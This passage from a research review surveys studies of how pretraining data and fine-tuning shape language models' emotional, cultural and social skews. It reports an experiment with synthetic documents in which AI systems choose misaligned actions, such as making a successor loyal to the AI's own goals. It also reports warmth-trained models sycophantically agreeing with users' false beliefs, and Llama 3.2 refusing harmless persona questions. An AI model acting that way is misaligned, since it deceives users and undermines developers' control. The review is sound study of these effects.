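The most extreme result comes from *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). In profiles written by Llama 3.1 70B, 98.8% of 500 men were gay or bisexual and only 4.2% of 500 women were heterosexual, unlike any real population. Post-training that rewards diversity could be responsible. The training text could also be responsible, because writers seldom call anyone heterosexual, so a model that has to name an orientation may seldom name that one. In that case, a corpus with far more straight couples than gay ones would lead the model to underrepresent straight people.

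### Emotion across languages and cultures

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, compared English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They first looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and sentences. For each of 271 emotions, they measured how far its embedding was from the others, then correlated these distances with those in another language. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model arranges the emotions the same way in both languages.

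| Compared with English | Separate model for each language | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, arranged emotions in other languages much more like English ones than the separate single-language models did. English changed less, with a correlation of 0.76 between its arrangements in the multilingual and English-only models, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the other languages. The separate models had learned from different collections of text, which may account for some of the difference. The training method can also reduce differences between languages. Developers trained one variant of XLM-RoBERTa to give an English sentence and its translation the same embedding, which discourages it from representing shame differently in English and Japanese, whatever the Japanese text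 contains.

Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, while shame is more accepted in Japan. Havaldar and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, which generates text, reflects this difference. They gave it six situations, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, and compared the probabilities of "I feel proud" and "I feel embarrassed" in English and Japanese. They found no consistent cultural pattern. This is weak evidence, since they added up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence, and a Japanese sentence may have more tokens than its English counterpart.

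Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 19 questions, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. They asked each question either in English, with a sentence such as "You live in Japan", or in a language such as Japanese, without naming a country. Two volunteers per language rated from 1 to 7 how much they would expect each reply from a native speaker. English replies scored highest. Replies in Chinese and Japanese scored lower than English replies to the same questions with the country named.

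In the study's main example, GPT-4 answers in Japanese that confronting a friend at the friend's home would be fun and exciting. The team treats this as a cultural mistake. But the Japanese word in the question, *taiketsu*, can also mean a contest, such as a video game match, and the cheerful reply may have been reasonable for that meaning. With two raters per language and 19 questions, a few ambiguous translations could affect the result.

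Naming a country in the prompt can introduce skews of its own. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini by assigning them 110 nationalities and asking which emotion they would feel during events from the ISEAR survey. The models gave shame more often for Asia-Pacific countries, fear and joy for African ones, and embarrassment for Western European ones. For a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 gave shame as a Chinese person, citing Confucian values, and anxiety as an American. The models' answers often differed from those of real respondents, particularly for negative emotions such as anger.

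So a model may sound too American when the prompt's language is its only clue to the culture, and too much like a national stereotype when the prompt names a country. Either skew could come from the training text, but Llama 3.2's refusals point to post-training. It refused to answer 6.0% of the time for Asia-Pacific nationalities and 3.3% to 3.8% of the time for other regions. When answering as a North Korean, it refused to say what it would feel if a father came home after a severe illness. Base models seldom refuse in this way, so post-training probably taught the model a caution that it applied unevenly.

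### Empathy towards different users

The tests so far ask a model to play or describe somebody. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, studied how models treat the user. They combined age, gender and culture into 315 user descriptions, some with one or more of the three left blank, and paired each with 300 events from ISEAR. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed the user's emotion and, separately, wrote a reply.

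The team used a word list to convert each guess into intensities of eight basic emotions. For example, "angry" has an anger score of 0.824. An automatic scorer called EPITOME rated the replies from 0 to 2 on three qualities: emotional reaction, interpretation of what the user wrote, and exploration of feelings the user had not mentioned. The team then calculated how much each score changed, on average, when the description included a particular attribute.

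Telling Llama 3 70B only that the user was 55 or older lowered its exploration score by 0.67. When the description could also contain a gender and a culture, adding the age lowered the score by only 0.003. It seems likely that adding any description changes the style of the reply, and that one more detail then makes little difference. If the user's age itself had caused the larger drop, a similar drop should have appeared in both cases.

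The combined descriptions also show the familiar pattern for anger, but the differences are tiny. Llama 3 70B guessed 0.003 more anger for men and 0.006 less for women. All four models guessed emotions poorly, with accuracies between 12% and 18% and typical errors of roughly 0.4 on the intensity scale. For users from Confucian cultures, the study's text reports a drop in emotional intensity of around 0.40, but its summary of results gives a drop of 0.035 for anger in Llama 3 70B. If the smaller figure is right, this effect is modest too.

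The content of the replies may matter more to users than these scores. Words such as "filial" and "piety" were typical of Llama's replies to people from Confucian cultures, and "dude" was typical of its replies to men. A Korean student who has failed an exam may not want to hear about filial piety. But few students would state their age, gender and culture before asking for help, and Malik and colleagues did not test how models respond to subtler cues.

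Automatic scoring adds further uncertainty because researchers can easily mistake a skew in the scorer for one in the model they are testing. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that scoring programs miss some of the emotion in what men write. Using several models as judges helps only if they do not share the same skew.

### Love stories about artificial people

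Most of these tests do not compare models' replies with human answers to the same prompt, but *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) does. In June 2019, before crowdworkers could use chatbots to write their answers, 250 American crowdworkers each continued a two-sentence story in which a human creates an artificial human, and then either the creator or another person falls in love with it. The prompt does not mention anyone's gender. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each continued the same openings 40 times.

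The model stories were less traditional about gender. Women created the artificial human in 25% of them, compared with 10% of the crowdworkers' stories. Same-sex relationships appeared in 12.5% of the model stories and 7.3% of the human ones. With only 80 model stories, that difference could be chance. But all ten same-sex stories came from GPT-4 and made up a quarter of its output, which is hard to explain by chance alone. However, the stories were not fully independent, since GPT-4 once continued the plot of its previous story even though Beguš had opened a separate chat.

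The descriptions of the characters were more conventional. The models called both male and female artificial humans intelligent 21 times, but mentioned beauty 19 times for the female ones and 3 times for the male ones. Some of that gap arises because more of the artificial humans were female. A gender skew can evidently shrink in the choice of scientist and still remain in descriptions of beauty.

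The human and model stories differed more in their plots than in their casts. Loneliness was a theme in 25 of the human stories and grief in 11. In one, a widower dresses an android in his dead partner's style of jeans and sweaters but knows that she isn't the same woman. Beguš found neither theme in the model stories. They typically began "Once upon a time" and introduced a brilliant inventor in a futuristic city. The romance seldom failed, and the stories typically ended with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries".

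The models made these omissions by default, even though their training data evidently included stories about lonely people who love artificial people. When Beguš gave them short passages from books and film scripts with a character's name hidden, they could supply the name for *Frankenstein*, *Her* and every film script she tried.

Beguš suspects that OpenAI gave GPT-4 additional training to make it more egalitarian. Both models reportedly learned from text up to September 2021, so newer text is unlikely to explain the difference between them. That fits her suggestion, but the models may have differed in many other ways. She did not test the base models, which might have shown whether post-training introduced the wider range of couples and the tidy endings.

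In May 2024 she collected another 50 love stories from Meta's Llama 3 70B and found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. They were similar either because Meta and OpenAI had used similar web text or because they had rewarded similar endings.

### Measuring the corpus and the model together

Beguš and the teams behind the other main tests in this section compared models' replies with a survey, a theory of stereotypes, stories written by people or an equal split between groups. None of them measured the same skew in their models' training text. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) makes a careful comparison with people by asking them and the models the same questions about how warm and competent various groups seem. This can show that a model shares a prejudice with the public, but not where the model got it.

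A stronger test would measure the skew in an open corpus, in the base model trained on it, and in the finished assistant. The Allen Institute's OLMo models would suit this test because the institute also publishes their pretraining and post-training data. Researchers could count the sentences in the corpus in which a man or a woman "felt angry" or "felt sad", and compare the probabilities each model gives to "angry" and "sad". Both models would have to complete the same sentences, because a base model does not reliably answer questions.

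Suppose they got these invented results, where each figure is the share of "angry" among the two words:

| | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Base model | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Finished assistant | 62% | 47% | 15 points |

Pretraining more than doubled the difference, and post-training brought it back down. Someone who saw only the corpus and the assistant would conclude instead that the model had copied its data. If post-training had removed the difference altogether, they might have concluded that the corpus had no influence.

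Even the full comparison would not show which sentences caused the skew. The base model might associate men with anger because of the sentences the researchers counted, or because of thousands of scenes in which men shout and break things but the text never says they "felt angry". To find out, researchers would have to change the training text and train the model again.

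## Experiments that change the pretraining mixture

In a controlled training experiment, two models differ only in their training data, so any difference in their replies most likely comes from the data. Comparing GPT-4 with Llama 2 can't support that conclusion, because they differ in too many other ways.

When researchers remove a source from the training data, they change something else too, because they must either train on less text or replace what they removed. Two models trained on identical data also differ a little, because training starts from random numbers. Researchers have to repeat the training runs to measure that difference.

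An early experiment avoided the first problem by swapping words, which, unlike filtering, keeps the length and subject of every page the same. In 2023, the team that built Pythia, a family of open models, went back to a late point in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and retrained the models from there. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Researchers could test the "angry men" skew similarly by exchanging men and women throughout a corpus. If the text is responsible, the skew in the replies should reverse.

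Such experiments are rare and use small models because training is expensive. The cost grows roughly with the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of training tokens. The WebOrganizer team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, and each took 183 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and each took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $35,000 at their assumed price. A WebOrganizer run would cost about $320 at the same price. Models of either size are far weaker than current assistants, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to those assistants.

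### Social reasoning under different mixtures

Wettig and colleagues trained the same model on different mixtures of their topics and formats. To choose the mixtures, they first trained 512 tiny models on random proportions. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts from the proportions how well a language model will do on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. They searched for the proportions with the best predicted results and trained the larger models on those.

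This improved general performance. The average score on nine tests rose from 51.6% with the original corpus to 53.7% with the best topic mixture, 53.4% with the best format mixture, and 54.6% with both together.

One of the nine tests, Social IQa, covers everyday social and emotional reasoning. Its questions describe a situation and ask what somebody will probably feel, want or do. An invented example is "Maya's brother forgot her birthday and rang the next day to apologise. How does he feel?", with the choices *guilty*, *proud* and *bored*. Random guessing among three choices gets 33% right.

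| Training text | Share on social life | Social IQa | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mixture chosen for MMLU | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 4.4% | 50.7% | 55.1% |
| Original corpus | 4.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Topic mixture chosen for both tests | 5.1% | 47.8% | 53.7% |
| Topic mixture chosen for HellaSwag | 6.1% | 47.6% | 51.2% |

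The format mixture chosen for both tests had the lowest Social IQa score, 47.4%. The differences in score are small, so we would need to know how precisely Social IQa measures them before concluding that selecting text for exam performance makes models worse at understanding people.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, set out the testing procedure that Wettig and colleagues used. It draws 1,000 questions from the 1,954 in Social IQa's validation set. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from drawing one set of questions rather than another, is

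SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ] = √[ 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 ] ≈ 1.6 percentage points

If two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times that of a single score, or 2.2 points. The difference would have to be about 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The largest drop, for the format mixture, is 2.5 points.

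That standard is too strict here, because all the models answered the same questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share *d* of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With *d* at 20%, this is 1.4 points, and the scores would have to differ by about 2.8 points to pass. A drop of 2.5 points would pass only if *d* were at most about 16%. The published tables do not give *d*, but two models that each get half the questions wrong could easily differ on more than 16% of them.

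The tables also give only one score for each mixture, so they do not show how much scores vary between runs on the same data. Across all 17 mixtures and filters, the Social IQa scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and chance could account for most of that. None of the drops is reliable evidence of harm to social reasoning, and the 0.8-point gain from the DCLM filter is even weaker evidence of a benefit.

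The experiment would clearly have shown a change in social reasoning as large as the one it found in science. On ARC-Easy, a school science test that also used 1,000 questions, the score rose from 62.2% to 70.3% with the topic mixture for both tests and to 71.9% with FineWeb-Edu.

There is also no sign that text about social life helped. The model with almost none of it scored higher on Social IQa than the model with the most, and across the six rows of the table the correlation between share and score is close to zero. The topic mixture for both tests contained slightly more such text than the original corpus, so a shortage can't explain that mixture's lower score. Perhaps models learn much the same things from novels, news and celebrity gossip, which are under other labels. Even 0.1% of 29 billion tokens is 29 million tokens, which may be enough for questions this simple. Or models of this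 size may be too weak to benefit from more.

Testing on all 1,954 questions would take little extra computing time and, with *d* at 20%, would lower the required difference from 2.8 points to 2.0. Gu and colleagues used fewer questions to save computing time, since they expected other factors, such as the wording of the prompt, to change scores more than the extra questions would. Repeat runs would still be necessary, and the model would still be picking the word "guilty" from a list, which is very different from writing to somebody who feels guilty.

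### Removing sources and hostile text

In an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. For nine of them, they removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources. They then trained each model further to answer questions and tested it on 27 datasets, including Social IQa, one of three they grouped as "common sense".

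All nine removals lowered the common-sense score relative to the model trained on everything. Removing books lowered it by 6.5, removing biomedical articles by 5.9, and removing code and mathematics by 5.8. Computer code is unlikely to teach nearly as much about everyday life as novels do, so the drop after removing books is weak evidence that novels teach models about people. More likely, the one model trained on everything happened to score well, which would make every removal look harmful.

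Removing the group labelled "Social" lowered the score by 3.5, although the group made up only about 1% of the training data. The label is misleading because the group contains film subtitles, chat logs from a software community, European Parliament proceedings and emails from the energy company Enron. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on conversations between friends or partners.

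The findings on hostile text are clearer. Longpre and colleagues took a version of C4 without its blocklist and scored the pages with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to strike readers as insulting, profane or threatening. They tested five cutoffs, removing the pages that scored above each one; the strictest left 61% of the data. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced less toxic language but were worse at recognising it, even after being trained specifically to do so. The model trained with the reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic pages, did best on every recognition test.

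The Pile experiments showed a similar trade-off. Removing books reduced both the models' toxic output and their ability to recognise toxicity. Books contained more profane and sexual language than the other sources, but a standard quality classifier also rated them highly. A developer who trains a model on novels for their well-written dialogue will therefore also train it on the insults and quarrels they contain.

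Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data could matter when someone pastes in a partner's message and asks whether it is threatening, because a model that has read little hostile text may miss the threat. However, the recognition tests covered hate speech and offensive remarks, mostly about social groups, and abuse within a couple often contains no offensive words. For example, "Where were you? I called your office" can be an innocent question or part of a pattern of control. The toxicity results make it plausible that filtering would also weaken a model's judgement of such messages, but Longpre and colleagues did not test this.

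Later work has mostly strengthened the case against removing all hostile text. Tice and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which some toxic text in pretraining helped models learn what to avoid and made the final models safer. Evidently, a model doesn't have to imitate all its training text, and whether it does may depend on later training.

### Text about AI

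Tice and colleagues changed a different part of the data, the text about AI. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A base model continuing a text that begins "You are an AI assistant" may draw on that writing to predict what the assistant would do. The team tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

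The first version was trained on the ordinary corpus. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main stage, and the team replaced them with repeats of documents that had passed. The third and fourth versions were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In the third version's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action, one that goes against what their developers or users want, while in the fourth version's, AI systems in similar situations chose the aligned action. The synthetic documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction passages.

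For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

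| Version | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Added documents: misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Added documents: aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The last two versions are the best matched. Both had about 2,800 synthetic documents per article question, and they differed mainly in what the AI chose to do in the story. The base model trained on the misaligned documents gave misaligned answers 51% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the aligned documents. The aligned documents also lowered the rate on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers to particular situations.

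The team asked every question in eight ways, using four prompt formats and both answer orders, because small models often pick whichever answer comes first. They lacked the resources for repeat runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is much too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be partly chance.

Guessing between two choices gives 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indecision more than a leaning towards misbehaviour. This doubt does not affect the result for the aligned documents, because 9% is far below 50%. The evidence that existing writing about AI makes models misbehave is weaker. It comes mainly from the filtered version's 31%, and the filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents, including many unrelated to misbehaviour.

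All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The gap between the ordinary version and the one with aligned documents shrank from 36 points to 22, so roughly 60% of it remained. This may be partly because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, and few dealt with the kinds of choice in the test.

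After post-training, the model whose training data had included documents about misaligned AI throughout surprisingly gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, as in the work on toxic text. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished models gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Similar documents therefore had opposite effects depending on when they appeared in training, which a corpus audit would miss.

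### From safety choices to relationships

These questions measured safety choices, and no one asked the models to comfort a widower or answer a user who said "I love you". The team came closest to testing emotional replies with a set of personality tests. The synthetic documents made little difference to the five broad traits that psychologists commonly measure, including agreeableness and emotional stability. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences. Apparently, a model can learn that an AI assistant should accept being switched off, and not become noticeably warmer as a result.

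The experiment shows that a model can learn how to act as an AI from documents about other AI systems. Presumably it could also learn how to talk about love this way. A base model trained on *Her*, news reports about people who marry their chatbots and many stories about lonely androids may draw on them when a user asks whether it has feelings. If so, its declaration of love would reflect how people write about AI more than how couples talk to each other.

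The effect may be weaker than in the safety experiment, where the synthetic documents made up about 1% of all tokens and closely resembled the test questions. Stories about AI in love are probably much rarer in ordinary training text, and they portray such an AI's behavior inconsistently. Post-training may also remove more of the effect, because some developers write explicit guidance on this subject, such as the trait that has Claude explain that it cannot develop deep or lasting feelings for users.

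Tice and colleagues also tested fiction, using 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a helpful AI. One was a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories, which totaled 881 million tokens, reduced misaligned answers much less than the synthetic documents did. The team suggests that stories spend many of their words on plot, scenery and other characters, and that situations such as accompanying a friend on a raft may be too different from a decision about shutting down an AI. The stories might have had more influence on how the model talks to a lonely user, but the team tested their effect only on the safety questions.

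Researchers could directly test how documents about relationships affect a model without training one from scratch. Adding the aligned documents only in the last billion tokens of pretraining, half of which were synthetic, gave 15% misaligned answers after post-training, close to the 13% from adding them throughout. Judging by the compute used in the full runs, each version of such an experiment would take perhaps a few hundred processor-hours, including post-training. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents in which an AI returns a user's love, and another copy documents in which it kindly explains that it can't. After identical post-training, they could tell both copies "I love you" and compare the replies.

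## Experiments that fine-tune on warm replies, first-person reactions and stories

Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining a new one, so researchers can train dozens of versions and repeat the runs. Three studies published in 2026 fine-tuned models on text related to emotion: replies reworded to sound warmer, short reactions to everyday setbacks, and stories about one person helping another. In all three, the models changed in ways the new text did not describe.

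### Warmer replies and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer manner makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. The sample was drawn equally from six kinds of conversation, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. In an invented example, "Take ibuprofen with food, because it can irritate the stomach" might become "Ouch, I'm sorry you're hurting! Do eat something with the ibuprofen, since it can be rough on the stomach."

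The team fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. For the four open models they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) describe how they measured warmth in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of the same study. The measure compares the probability that GPT-2, a small, old model, gives a text after "The friend said" with the probability it gives the same text after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team compared each original model with the version saved after two passes. People also rated the new versions' replies as warmer.

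The tests consisted of 500 trivia questions, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 on conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the team checked its marking against people's. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

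To estimate the overall effect, the team used a logistic regression, which works with the odds of a mistake, *p*/(1 − *p*), and allows for differences between models and tests:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = model and test terms + 0.4266 × warm

Here *warm* is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one. Since e to the power of 0.4266 is about 1.53, warmth training multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 1.53. The number of extra mistakes depends on how many the model made before warmth training.

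| Original error rate | Odds | Odds × 1.53 | Warm error rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.042 | 0.064 | 6.0% | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.383 | 27.7% | 7.7 points |
| 35% | 0.538 | 0.825 | 45.2% | 10.2 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 points across all the questions. The headline figures are larger. The article's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, and a press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) says warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model, test and user message, since the average rise was below 9 points on every test. The 7.43-point average is a better guide to the usual effect.

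### Sad users and mistaken users

The team then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user voiced sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. So the extra errors came with sadness in particular, which is unfortunate in a model that people may turn to when they are sad. (The preprint set the 11.9 against a baseline of 6.8 and said the gap had "nearly doubled". The journal article uses 7.43, which makes the increase 60%.)

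The team also tested how the models handle users' mistakes by adding a false belief to questions, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the article's main illustration, a user who feels down says that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Warm models can also fail by answering vaguely. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

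The 11-point gap is weaker evidence of added sycophancy than it looks, because false beliefs raised the original models' error rates too. Suppose they raised an original model's rate from 20% to 35%. According to the table above, multiplying the odds by the same 1.53 would widen the gap between the warm and original models from 7.7 to 10.2 points, even if warmth did not increase agreement with false beliefs any more than it increased other mistakes.

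### Cold replies as a control

Fine-tuning on any text can damage a model, so the team first checked for general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Controlling for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

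The most informative check was to train Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on a second rewrite of the same conversations, in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Both rewrites were based on the same old ChatGPT conversations, so flaws in those conversations can't explain why the warm models made more errors than the cold ones.

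The comparison is best controlled for the two open models, whose warm and cold versions had identical training settings. Cold training of GPT-4o was unstable, so the team had to use a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step. This change could explain part of the difference between the two GPT-4o versions. The rewrites may also have differed in more than warmth, as the team acknowledges, since a concise reply has less room for anything except the answer.

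My main doubt would be about the rewriting itself, if a report could have doubts.

The team compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the rest might not be (when a check of *n* items finds no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/*n*). If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while adding sympathy, the models were trained on examples of the behaviour that the tests later found.

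Instructing models in the prompt to be warm, without fine-tuning, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. When the prompt also included false beliefs, the instruction raised errors by up to 14 points in Qwen 2.5 32B and 12 in Llama 3.1 70B. These models weren't trained on the rewritten replies, so faulty rewriting can't fully explain the increase in errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model learns the two habits together. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier post-training. They tested neither explanation. Training on replies that are warm but still disagree, such as a good therapist's, could test the first. If it is right, the effect should shrink.

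Few questions about relationships have an answer that a program can grade. In a supplementary test, the team found early evidence that warm models also too readily affirm people who ask for personal advice.

### Reactions written from a core belief

Training on warm replies changes a model's manner, but Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change something closer to its self-image in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's passing thoughts, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they attempt things. If language models have picked up the same pattern, training one only on the passing thoughts should also change the core belief and its other effects.

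The team used six beliefs in three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They adapted 173 everyday situations from cases that a psychiatrist recalled, and combined them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each combination, GPT-4o wrote one short reaction expressing each belief and one neutral reaction, which gave 343 reactions per belief (342 for lovable). Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The team then trained a separate adapter for each belief in each of ten open models, which had from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

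To measure the result, they wrote an inventory of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinicians who did not know the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, where guessing would give 16.7%. The models never wrote anything. The team scored each reply *r* by its average log probability per token,

score(r) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t | the question and the tokens before t)

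where *n* is the number of tokens, and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice. Suppose one reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.25 each. The short reply is more probable as a whole, but its average is −1.54 and the long one's is −1.39, so the long one wins. Averaging keeps a reply from losing merely because it is long.

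The inventory covers eight levels of Beck's model, with 12 situations each. The team excluded immediate thoughts, which was the level they had trained, and two other levels that overlapped with the training questions. The remaining five were general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. On these, the models chose the trained belief an average of 16.7% of the time before training and 31% to 41% of the time afterward, an increase of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points. All ten models showed an increase at all five levels.

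The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices on its own side, positive or negative. If training had only made a model gloomier, the model would have chosen all three negative beliefs more often, and the trained belief would have made up a third of its negative choices. So part of the change was general mood and part was specific to the belief.

### The neutral control and the four framings

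To control for the effect of fine-tuning itself, the team trained three of the models on the neutral reactions, three times each with different random seeds. This raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Even so, every belief adapter chose its own belief more often than the matching neutral adapter did, by 5 to 17 points for "worthy".

The study also reports that the average difference between belief and neutral adapters equals the original shift, 22.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B. This average adds no evidence beyond the separate comparisons, because it has to equal the original shift. A model picks one reply per situation, so a neutral adapter's gains on some beliefs must cancel its losses on others.

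In another experiment, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in different ways. The table gives the shift towards the trained belief, in points, at the five untrained levels.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of somebody called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| An entry in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
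| An example on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four framings, so poor learning of some framings doesn't explain the differences in effect. The report of Sam's thoughts kept at least three-quarters of the effect, and the worksheet examples kept at least half. This is relevant to pretraining, where nearly all text about feelings is about someone other than an AI assistant. However, the framings also differed in layout, and the first-person thought record had less effect than the report about Sam. Evidently, it matters more whether the model produces a sentence as its own turn in a conversation than whether the sentence says "I".

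### What the beliefs did outside the inventory

The team also gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an added option. On questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version had answered correctly without that option, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability. In the first Llama 3.1 8B run, the probability was 9.8% for the incapable version and 3.1% for the capable one. In Qwen3 8B, it was 20.3% and 3.6%.

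The incapable version still usually gave an answer. Because the comparison is between two trained versions, part of the ratio may come from the capable version being more willing to answer. The wording of the training text does not explain the ratio, since "I don't know" occurs in 4 of the 343 incapable reactions. It occurs in 5 of the worthless reactions, which had a smaller effect on this test.

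"Worthless" versions were also less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in the Llama and Qwen models and 6.9 in Gemma. Someone writing dialogue for a self-effacing companion character might well get a similar result unintentionally.

The results for "unlovable", the belief closest to relationships, were much less clear. Training on it raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative ones, so the inventory's replies may partly explain this result. Outside the inventory, unlovable versions predicted worse treatment from other people than lovable versions did, by 11.6 to 14.7 points, as the team had expected. But the other two negative beliefs had effects of 8.1 to 12.3 points on the same measure. These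 results give little evidence of a fear of rejection distinct from a generally low opinion of oneself.

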